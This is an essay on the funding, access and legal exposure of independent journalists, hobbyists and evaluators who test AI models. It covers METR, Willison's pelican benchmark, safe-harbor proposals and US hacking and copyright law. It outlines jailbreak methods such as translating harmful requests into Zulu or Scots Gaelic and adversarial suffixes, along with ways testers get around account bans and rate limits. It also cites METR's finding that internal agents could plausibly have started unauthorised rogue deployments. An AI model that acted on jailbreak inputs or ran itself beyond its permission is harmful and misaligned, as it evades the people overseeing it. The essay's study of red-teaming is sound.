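# Independent journalism and hobbyist testing of AI models: who pays, who grants access, and who bears the legal risk

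## Who examines AI models from outside, and what each group lives on

Outside scrutiny of AI means testing and reporting on AI models by people who do not work for the company that made them. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A developer tests its own model before release and usually publishes a system card, a document that describes those tests and the risks the company knows of. This arrangement is weak because the company chooses what to test and what to publish. At a 2024 workshop that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy helped organize, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing group Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves."

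Outsiders check some of that work. A few have contracts with the developers, but many others are unlicensed testers, meaning reporters, academics and hobbyists who have neither a contract nor an official mandate. These testers fall roughly into four groups, though some belong to two.

### The four groups and their incomes

Reporters read system cards, interview researchers and employees, try the products and explain what they found to a general audience. Most draw a salary from a publisher, but Timothy B. Lee works for himself. He has written *Understanding AI*, a Substack newsletter, full-time since March 2023. His *Disclosure Statement* lists every source of his financial support since 2008. The newsletter has no outside donors or investors. It has provided more than 90 percent of his income since the start of 2024, and he expects it to be his only income in 2026. His largest other recent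 source of income was the Ride AI summit, an April 2025 conference for which he recruited speakers and took a percentage of ticket sales. He did not sell the conference's sponsorships.

Independent evaluators are organizations outside the developers that build sets of tasks, run models through them many times and report the results. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) and assesses whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of frontier companies, which build the most advanced models. It does use "significant free tokens" from these companies, tokens being the units of text by which they bill for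 the use of a model. This is a valuable gift to an organization that runs models all day, so accepting it is closer to accepting money than it may seem.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that publishes data and benchmarks on AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, most of its money comes from grants and donations, but it also takes funding from large AI companies and has done projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before it agrees to a partnership, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over what it publishes. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

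A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its maker trained or instructed it to refuse. People look for jailbreaks out of curiosity, for reputation, for prize money and in some cases for crime, and communities have formed around the skill. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at the threat-intelligence service Open Measures, says this niche interest has become an ecosystem with its own division of labor, mainly on 4chan, Discord and Telegram. Open Measures was looking for cybercrime, so its account leans toward people who sell stolen data.

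People can sell the same skill lawfully to companies and contest organizers, which pay for red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail to find its faults. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prize money for people who find ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. Contests pay only after the work is done, and only those who succeed, so prizes are a poor substitute for a wage. Many members of these communities use pseudonyms, so it is hard to say how many earn anything.

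Some reviewers test each new model with their own benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Simon Willison, an open-source programmer who co-created the web framework Django, has for some years asked every major language model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing has to be an SVG, an image format written as code, so a model that produces text must work out in code where the beak and the wheels go. On 10 November, Willison (2026) tried Muse Ember, a model from Meta, at each of its six reasoning levels, which set how much it works through a problem before answering. At one level the model failed to return a complete drawing, and more reasoning did not reliably produce a better drawing. Overall, the pelicans were about as good as those from Muse Wonder, a model that costs forty times as much. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, calls this one of the most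 famous informal benchmarks in AI, though Willison himself calls it "deeply unscientific".

Willison's *About me* lists income from sponsors, occasional ads, a share of Twitter's advertising revenue, consulting and training. Readers who give $10 or more a month get a short digest. He has taken no payments from companies that sell language models, except that OpenAI paid for his time at a preview of GPT-5 that it filmed for a video. OpenAI asked for no control over what he wrote, only that he not publish before an agreed date. Willison had long refused sponsorship for fear of damaging his credibility, but in February 2026 he began selling a one-line banner by the week to offset "the opportunity cost of not taking a full-time job".

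### What each group can see

The public chat product is open to anyone with an account. A tester there sees the model as customers do, with the company's hidden instructions, filters and usage caps in place. That suits a reporter who wants to know what an ordinary customer gets. The paid programming interface, or API, lets a tester's own software send prompts in bulk and charges by the token. This makes large tests possible with some money and patience, and without anyone's permission. One example is Castillo's study of whether AI companies train their models for the pelican test. According to Willison, Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles and ran each of the 48 prompts three times through seven models, for a total of 1,008 drawings.

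Both routes open only after the model is released. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class testers who rely on the commercial product as having no access before release. They see three drawbacks. The product's safeguards can hide what the model can do. Usage limits can keep a tester from running enough trials for a statistically significant result. And if the model has a dangerous capability, the public already has it by the time outside testers can look for it.

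AI developers give some testers and reviewers early access, which lets them use a model before its public release. Willison often gets it, under an embargo or a nondisclosure agreement and with free API credits. Outside evaluators get it too. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered offensive cybersecurity, deception and planning laboratory work, among other things. The time is usually short. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluator Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that testers have only rarely had a model more than a few weeks before launch, and that developers still decide whether to grant access.

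Testers with early access can still differ a great deal in how far into the model they can look. Charnock and colleagues distinguish:

- black-box access, in which the tester sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning;
- grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gave to the words it might have written;
- white-box access, which opens the internals fully and lets the tester fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on new examples.

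They treat information about the model and time to work as separate scales, because a developer can provide plenty of one and little of another. Moving up any of these scales mainly reduces false negatives, cases in which the tester misses a dangerous capability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means on these scales.

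A few outside evaluators get access to more than the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they need it because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR needed more than an API key to conclude, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust.

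That autumn the companies expanded evaluators' access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

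Reporters, jailbreakers and most hobbyists have no such access. They work with the chat product and the API, though a favored reviewer may get a preview. Reporters can also draw on employees who are willing to talk, a source that testing cannot replace.

### Why the work is hard to pay for

If a tester spends a week establishing that a popular model gives wrong drug doses and publishes the result, any number of people can use the result without using it up. The tester also cannot restrict it to people who pay, because other outlets repeat it, and if the company corrects the model, every user benefits, including those who never heard of the test. Economists call something with these two properties a public good, and markets tend to supply too little of it.

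Suppose a test costs $5,000 and is worth a dollar to each of 100,000 people. Its total value is $100,000, twenty times its cost. A tester who collects two cents of each dollar through subscriptions or a banner ad takes in $2,000 and loses $3,000 overall. A paywall recovers part of the value, mostly from people who want the news early or well explained. Willison instead keeps the blog free and sends sponsors a shorter digest, so they pay to save time.

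AI testing also has a difficulty that most public goods lack. The tester needs access to the model, and for most leading models a single company decides who may use it and how. A tester can use a released product as an ordinary customer, but can't buy access to an unreleased model or a company's monitoring logs. Even customers can lose their accounts, because the terms of service of several large developers restrict this kind of testing. Researchers therefore asked the companies to protect good-faith testers from suspension and lawsuits, in a proposal Goldman describes in *Experts call for legal 'safe harbor'*.

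To continue the example, suppose early access is worth $10,000 a year to the tester in extra readers and free credits, and a harsh finding raises the chance of losing it by 33 percentage points. The expected loss is about $3,300 a year, more than the finding earns. The tester therefore has a financial reason to avoid harsh findings, even if nobody at the company makes a threat. Open-weight models are the exception, because their makers publish the model's parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and no one can take it back.

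### Independence of money, of access and of publication

People often call an examiner "independent" without saying which of three kinds of independence they mean. An examiner has independence of money if the company it examines does not pay for the work. It has independence of access if it can run its tests, and rerun them after an unwelcome result, without the company's consent. It has independence of publication if the company has no editorial control, meaning no power to approve, cut or block what the examiner publishes.

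An examiner can have one of these without the others. Epoch AI takes money from companies it writes about but insists on its freedom to publish. METR refuses their money but depends on them heavily for access. Under the agreements for METR's 2026 pilot, the companies could not veto the industry-wide report. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval. The companies could still redact non-public information about themselves, and until they approved the use of that information, they could withdraw without METR telling anyone. METR is unusually frank in saying that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design and some smaller judgments. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. A careful editor with no relationship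 to protect might have made some of the same cuts, but readers cannot tell which ones.

Access also brings obligations that outlast any one test. METR (2026) explains that its new staff practice responding to sensitive questions in mock sessions. In its confidentiality rules, METR also warns them against betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. Lee, whose income comes from readers, has less access and less to keep confidential.

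Anthropic's announcement defines independence for its own evaluators as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. The financial conditions are easy to check, but operational independence is harder to reconcile with a team that works in the company's offices on its computers.

### Authority over a test and over what it runs on

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design authority, the power to decide what to test, which measures to use, and how to score and report the results, from infrastructure authority, which is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Willison is a clear case of design authority without infrastructure authority. He alone decides what a model must draw and how good the drawing is, but vendors' machines generate nearly every drawing.

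That application is an extension, since Adan and colleagues have yet to code evaluators of this kind in rich countries. They began with Africa, assessing 47 of more than 200 candidate sources in detail and keeping twelve evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. Three researchers each coded every case using public documents, then settled their differences by discussion. They recorded who held each kind of authority, the terms on which the project got its resources, whether the test suited its purpose, and how independent the African participants were. Under an important coding rule, a philanthropic grant counts as infrastructure that the evaluator holds, because nobody can withdraw it at will during the funded period, whereas credits from a technology company count as partial control at best.

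| What African participants held | Projects | Their independence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of authority, or only a share of the design | Two international joint tests with Kenyan participation; a medical audit led from Georgia Tech; an ultrasound study led from Barcelona | None in one joint test, minimal in the other; not assessed in the two studies |
| Design, but not infrastructure | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench; two reviews that ran no models | Partial; in the reviews, independence of analysis only |
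| Design and at least part of the infrastructure | Lelapa AI; Sunbird AI; SAfriSenti | Partial for Lelapa AI; high for the other two |

Uhura is typical of the middle row. Masakhane, an African research community, designed the benchmark and had people translate its questions into six African languages. It then tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their APIs with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked for OpenAI. The two projects that reached high independence were both inexpensive. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied speech recognition with a foundation grant and about 20 hours of processor time. SAfriSenti, a South African university project on the sentiment of tweets, had no dedicated funding and relied on university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. The Barcelona study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so hardware was not the obstacle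 there either, yet the African hospitals supplied scans and had no documented part in the design or analysis.

Adan and colleagues conclude that design authority without infrastructure authority never produced more than partial independence. They concede that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, and that twelve cases show a pattern rather than a statistical result. Caution is also needed because Sunbird trained and tested its own models, and SAfriSenti adapted existing ones on computers it owned or rented, so neither had to ask a company for access to the models it examined. A team that wants to know how Claude or ChatGPT behaves in Kiswahili cannot do the same, however large its grant.

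To check whether poverty explains the whole pattern, the researchers also coded the three joint testing exercises that an international network of government AI safety institutes published in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The 29 records cover ten member institutes, nearly all from rich countries. For each record, they noted whether the institute led, contributed new tests or only translated and analyzed, and whether it ran any models. Every institute that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented model run in any of the three. Because Canada is rich, this is evidence against national income as the full explanation, but the reports may have omitted some roles, and Canada may have preferred the one it had.

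Kenya's role grew from annotating and analyzing answers in Kiswahili in the February 2025 exercise to building ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation by July. But Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them within its own framework. The automated scorers in that exercise disagreed with human reviewers between 15 and 41 percent of the time, depending on which model did the scoring, and in most risk categories they did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues argue that the people best placed to notice these errors had the least control over the scoring, though they do not claim that the division of authority caused the errors.

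## The case for protecting unlicensed testers from legal risk

A developer's safety staff and invited testers are few compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use its models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that this small group will miss flaws that a larger and more varied one would find, and that fear of the companies keeps many outsiders from testing. The paper calls on developers to promise a safe harbor that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts.

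The work of one co-author, Zheng-Xin Yong of Brown University, shows what they have in mind. OpenAI spent six months on safety work, with help from more than 50 outside experts, before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that year Yong and two colleagues used Google Translate to put harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back. By trying several of these languages in turn, they got harmful answers to 79 percent of the requests. They needed no special access, only the idea of trying these languages.

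The more people test a model, the more likely one of them is to find an obscure flaw. If each tester has a 1 percent chance of finding it, ten invited testers working independently have about a 10 percent chance between them, while 500 volunteers have better than 99 percent. If fear of reprisal keeps away nine in ten of the volunteers, the remaining 50 have about a 40 percent chance. Real testers copy one another, so a real crowd would do less well. But copying also makes deterrence more harmful. Longpre and colleagues observe that many researchers start only after watching others go first, so suspending one early tester may discourage a whole line of research.

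Fear can also distort the work of people who go ahead with testing. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers may choose milder attacks over dangerous ones, or test text when images would be more revealing. Others share their most sensitive findings only with close contacts, or publish late. In a June 2024 policy paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre accused AI companies of "implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers" who demonstrate safety flaws.

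Nobody has a good estimate of how many people this silences. The 2024 paper relies on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, who acknowledge that this sample omits everyone who was too worried to start. It also overrepresents people with a grievance, so it could understate or overstate the problem. For ordinary software, a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reported survey results in *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016). Sixty percent of security researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. I would be surprised if AI testers felt no such fear, but the figure can't simply be applied to them, because it records what people in a neighboring field said they might do ten years ago.

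### Losing the account

Account suspension is the reprisal that has clearly happened. A developer's terms of service usually let it close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and a researcher may also need that account for other projects. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so the cases are hard for others to check.

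The best-documented case involves Reid Southen, a film artist and another of the paper's co-authors, who showed with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator would produce close copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen repeatedly and kept the subscription fees. It also added a warning to its terms that users who tried to violate others' intellectual property might face legal action or a permanent ban. Southen opened new accounts and finished the project. Longpre and colleagues put the cost of such suspensions at hundreds of dollars and note that testers also have to get around bans on credit cards and email addresses.

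Other cases are less detailed. In *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, Boucher reports that a service banned him in 2024 for this kind of testing. *MasterKey*, a study of jailbreaks, left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiment partly because repeated failed jailbreaks led to suspension. But it tested OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots without reporting any trouble. Enforcement therefore seems inconsistent, and Longpre and colleagues themselves describe OpenAI's as often lax.

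Testers can avoid suspension by using open-weight models, which partly explains why so much of this research concentrated on Meta's Llama models. But this does little for anyone who wants to examine a closed product with millions of users. Open weights can also come with legal conditions. The Llama 2 license, for example, ended the rights of users who brought certain intellectual-property lawsuits over the model's outputs.

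### Anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. The law worried researchers for years because a prosecutor could argue that anyone who broke a website's terms had exceeded their authorization.

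Two decisions have weakened that argument. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating false profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. A federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking those terms would not be a crime under the act. A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled for a police sergeant who had looked up a license plate in a police database in return for money. The Court reasoned that the act concerns whether a person may enter a part of a computer system, and the sergeant was allowed to use that database, even though his purpose was improper. On this reasoning, a tester with a valid account who asks a chatbot a forbidden question has broken a contract but has probably not committed a hacking offense.

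A tester who returns after a ban faces more legal risk. The Court in *Van Buren* left open whether a written policy can close off part of a system or only a technical barrier can. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the act when it kept using Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. Someone in Southen's position could face a similar claim, though the decision predates *Van Buren* and involved a commercial service.

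Prosecution looks unlikely for most testers. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, which it defines as testing a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, mainly to improve security. Getting a chatbot to produce racist hiring advice doesn't obviously fit that definition, so Longpre and colleagues propose extending it to cover testing for any behavior a company's usage policy forbids. The department can change its policy, and the policy does not stop a company from suing.

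In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit, alleging that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products to make ChatGPT reproduce articles. OpenAI did not sue the newspaper over the testing, but a reporter without the *Times*'s lawyers might still read the filing as a warning.

### Copyright law and the 2024 ruling

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bars people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Security researchers already have one. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research into bias in generative AI, and supporters asked the Office to widen it to other harmful outputs.

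Longpre spoke for the exemption at an April 2024 hearing, recorded in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024). The Justice Department's computer-crime section had written to stress the value of such research. Steven Englund, representing a group of copyright owners, replied that if researchers' real fear was breaking a service's terms, an exemption couldn't help them, because the Office has no power over contracts.

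That October the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian did so. Her reasons, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out at length, were mostly good news for testers. She concluded that the usual methods of AI testing probably do not break section 1201 in the first place:

- **New accounts.** A login system does control access, and hacking it could violate the law. But a tester who signs up again with a different card and phone number is using valid credentials. Most district courts to consider the question have held that this is not circumvention, even without permission.
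- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. Testers can stay within them by waiting longer between requests, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how. Perlmutter thought that switching between internet addresses was also unlikely to count as circumvention.
- **Guardrails.** Developers use filters, hidden instructions and extra training to stop a model producing harmful material. None of these works like a lock that needs a key, since an almost endless variety of prompts will get through. The system also appears to process a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other.

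Her reasoning was hardest to apply to the adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly random text that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. She thought this was the closest to traditional circumvention, but she was not convinced that it disables the model's training any more than clever wording does.

Perlmutter also found that the companies' control of their own platforms, rather than copyright law, held researchers back. Midjourney could still close an account if section 1201 did not exist. Supporters of the exemption had offered no specific example of research that the section had stopped, and she pointed to several published studies in which researchers had attacked commercial models without apparent trouble. She did not require a lawsuit or a threatening letter, but she thought the lack of any concrete example mattered when the legal claim looked so doubtful. She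 also worried that an exemption could do harm by implying that testers outside its terms were breaking the law.

This is strong evidence against treating section 1201 as a major obstacle, though it is weak evidence about deterrence in general. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigned for the exemption, welcomed the clarification, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains why. However, Perlmutter ruled on a thin record, and a court could disagree with her. The NTIA, which the Register consults on these exemptions, agreed with nearly all of her reading of the section, but its *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) still supported an exemption.

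She invited researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 was hurting their work. The next round is now under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions closed on 24 August, and the Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will need a full review. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

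### Images that are illegal to make

A company's promise not to sue does not protect a tester from criminal prosecution. This matters most for images of child sexual abuse. Testing whether an image generator will produce them may itself be an offense, because creating or possessing such an image can be illegal whatever the purpose. US federal law has no general exception for research. It offers a defense to someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the authorities, but that is of little use for systematic testing.

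Researchers can sometimes design their studies to avoid the problem. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched for abuse images in LAION-5B, a huge public list of links to pictures that developers had used to train image generators. He compared the pictures' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images and had the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirm the matches. This method works for a collection of existing pictures but not for a new image that a model generates, because no one has a fingerprint of it yet.

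People without Stanford's contacts can get into trouble by accident. 404 Media reported in December 2025 that Google had suspended the accounts of Mark Russo, an app developer who had uploaded a public AI training set to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. I know of no good-faith AI tester who has been prosecuted over such images, but the penalties are so severe that a careful person might avoid this work even if the chance of prosecution were tiny.

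In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorize AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate abuse imagery. This removes an obstacle for the organizations the government picks, but a hobbyist who ran the same test would still be committing an offense. That seems right to me for this one kind of testing, because false claims of research would do grave harm and a few specialist bodies can do most of the testing.

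### Lawsuits and subpoenas against critics

Publishing a finding carries separate risks from making it. A company that dislikes a report can sue for defamation or a related wrong. Truth is a defense, and in the United States a well-known company would usually have to prove that the writer knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. But even defendants who win have to pay lawyers long before they do. Many US states have anti-SLAPP laws (for "strategic lawsuit against public participation"), which let a court throw out a weak case early and often make the losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. Congress has not passed a federal equivalent.

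Two lawsuits by X Corp., which runs Elon Musk's social network X, show how much this depends on where a company sues. Both concern social media, but the defendants' methods were close to those of AI testers. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the network. X alleged, among other things, that the group had broken X's terms of service by collecting posts and had violated the CFAA. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, partly under the state's anti-SLAPP law, and wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. Under the ruling, X could not use a breach-of-contract claim to recover the money it lost when advertisers left.

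X sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, in Texas in November 2023 after it published screenshots of major brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X said the group had engineered this by following only extremists and big brands, then refreshing the page until the advertisements appeared. A developer could say much the same about almost any jailbreak, because testers deliberately look for conditions in which a system fails. The federal appeals court that covers Texas does not apply the state's anti-SLAPP law, and in August 2024 the judge let the case go ahead. By then Media Matters had laid off staff. According to the *New York Times*, its legal bills from this and related disputes had reached about $15 million by the summer of 2025. Bills that size would ruin nearly any tester in this field, even one whose findings were correct.

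In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to an NBC News story whose own funding was later debated. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. OpenAI's demands included his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, and that Encode had itself entered the case by filing a brief on Musk's side. That reasonably explains some questions to Encode, but it is harder to see why it justified such broad demands to groups that had taken no part in the lawsuit. Tyler Johnston, who runs one of those groups, the Midas Project, has said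 that insurers then refused to cover it.

These groups were campaigning against OpenAI rather than testing its models, so the episode is only indirect evidence about testers. It shows that a critic can bear legal costs without being sued. State shield laws help many professional reporters resist demands for their sources and notes, but how well they protect an unpaid blogger varies. The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues propose would do little in a case like this, since it covers research on a company's systems and not everything the company's critics say.

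### What the safe harbor would promise

Under the proposal, developers would voluntarily make two commitments, one legal and one technical. The legal commitment is an agreement not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's published rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. More than 350 people eventually signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

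Under the technical half, which covers accounts, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, and would not restrict research merely because the findings might hurt its interests. It would offer a research access program with independent and timely review. Anyone it suspended could appeal through an open process, and it would restore accounts closed by mistake. I think this half matters more, given how the risks compare. Suspensions have happened repeatedly, and Perlmutter quoted the paper's remark that legal protection does not prevent them.

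In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company lists, report flaws promptly and avoid disrupting the service or invading anyone's privacy. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also have to keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This delay suits computer scientists better than reporters, who may want to warn readers right away that a chatbot is giving children dangerous advice. A reporter could publish the general finding without the exact prompts, but the proposal doesn't settle what counts as a detail.

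In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "sole discretion" in their safe harbors to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company embarrassed by a finding could therefore decide whether the person who made it deserved protection. Longpre and colleagues call removing that power the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. If a dispute arose, the researcher would have to justify their conduct afterward, in court if necessary.

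"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggests letting universities, nonprofits or a public body decide which researchers' accounts to protect from suspension. One such body is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers computing power and data. Each organization would approve its own researchers and answer for any misuse through its access keys. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role in giving outside researchers access to Meta's social media data. The paper says this would achieve little if companies chose only a few friendly partners. As a fallback, it proposes an appeals process with published criteria and outcomes, preferably under independent review.

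### What companies offered in 2024 and offer now

For the 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account, and left out jailbreaks and hateful or false output. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they enforced their rules. The researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though the limits remained unclear. The change was small, but it shows that a company could make such a promise quickly when it wanted to.

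OpenAI's terms at the start of 2026 still barred users from bypassing its safety measures. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbade jailbreaking its products to obtain harmful output without its prior authorization, which an unlicensed tester by definition lacks. However, the companies have opened more official routes for reporting what testers find. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of serious safety and abuse risks even when they are not security vulnerabilities. OpenAI also invites good-faith hackers to report weaknesses in its systems. A bounty helps testers who want to tell the company about a problem and perhaps get paid, but it is less useful to those who mainly want to tell the public or whose findings fall outside the categories the company has chosen.

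HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, has tried to standardize legal protection for testers. In January, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a statement that any organization can adopt to authorize good-faith testing of its AI systems and protect the testers from legal action. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it builds on the company's existing statement for conventional security research and on the Justice Department's 2022 policy. HackerOne considers a safe harbor a necessary first step for any AI testing program, but it has a commercial interest in that view because it makes its money from such programs.

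Standard wording helps because a volunteer can't hire a lawyer to compare the terms of ten companies, but can learn one statement and look for it. However, a company can authorize tests only on systems it controls. If a tester examines a shopping assistant that a retailer built on OpenAI's model, the retailer's promise does not bind OpenAI, which could still close the account.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, addresses what should happen after someone finds a flaw in an AI model. Many flaws affect several companies, because models share training data and methods, and a jailbreak written for one often works on others. A tester who reports a flaw to only one company may leave the rest exposed. The paper proposes a standard report form, so that a developer can reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is; disclosure programs that cover more than security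 and include safe harbors; and a shared center that would pass each report to every developer it concerns. Software security has worked in roughly this way for decades. AI flaws are harder to handle this way, because a model may misbehave on only one attempt in twenty, and people disagree about whether some answers are flaws.

### Attackers who pose as researchers

The most obvious objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. A person who wants help writing malware could say they were testing whether the model would provide it. A company that had promised to leave researchers alone might then hesitate to close the account.

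Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what a person did, not on what they called themselves. Someone who sold the malware, never reported the flaw, or broke the law would lose protection. They add that the present arrangement favors attackers, who ignore terms of service, while honest researchers avoid the weaknesses that attackers use.

I find the legal half of this argument convincing. The threat of a breach-of-contract suit deters few criminals from misusing a chatbot, so a company gives up very little by promising not to sue honest testers, and it can still sue everyone else.

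The reply is weaker for accounts, because a court can decide months later whether someone acted in good faith, but a company has to decide right away whether to cut them off. Suppose its filters flag 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to genuine researchers. A reviewer who gets 95 percent of cases right would clear 95 of the researchers, along with 495 other people. Most of the 495 might just be curious, but if even a few were seeking help with a biological weapon, clearing them would do more harm than wrongly suspending the researchers and apologizing later. A company therefore can't safely exempt everyone who says they are doing research.

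Checking people in advance helps screen out attackers, since they would have to approach a university or nonprofit, usually under a real name, and that organization would lose its access if it vouched for the wrong person. It would also exclude many of the people the proposal is meant for. A teenager who finds jailbreaks under a pseudonym has no university to vouch for them, and a freelance reporter may not want one to approve a story. For most subjects, such as bias, false medical advice or copied film stills, a company could let these people keep testing and review any suspension quickly, because a wrong decision does limited harm. For weapons and serious cyberattacks, the company has good reason to ask who they are first.

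## The case for licensed auditors

A safe harbor protects people who test AI models they can already access. It doesn't give them access to a company's internal results, require anyone to run a dull but important test, or keep a project going after its volunteer takes a full-time job. Supporters of licensed auditors therefore want qualified professionals with a guaranteed right to inspect AI companies to take over work that now depends on goodwill and spare time.

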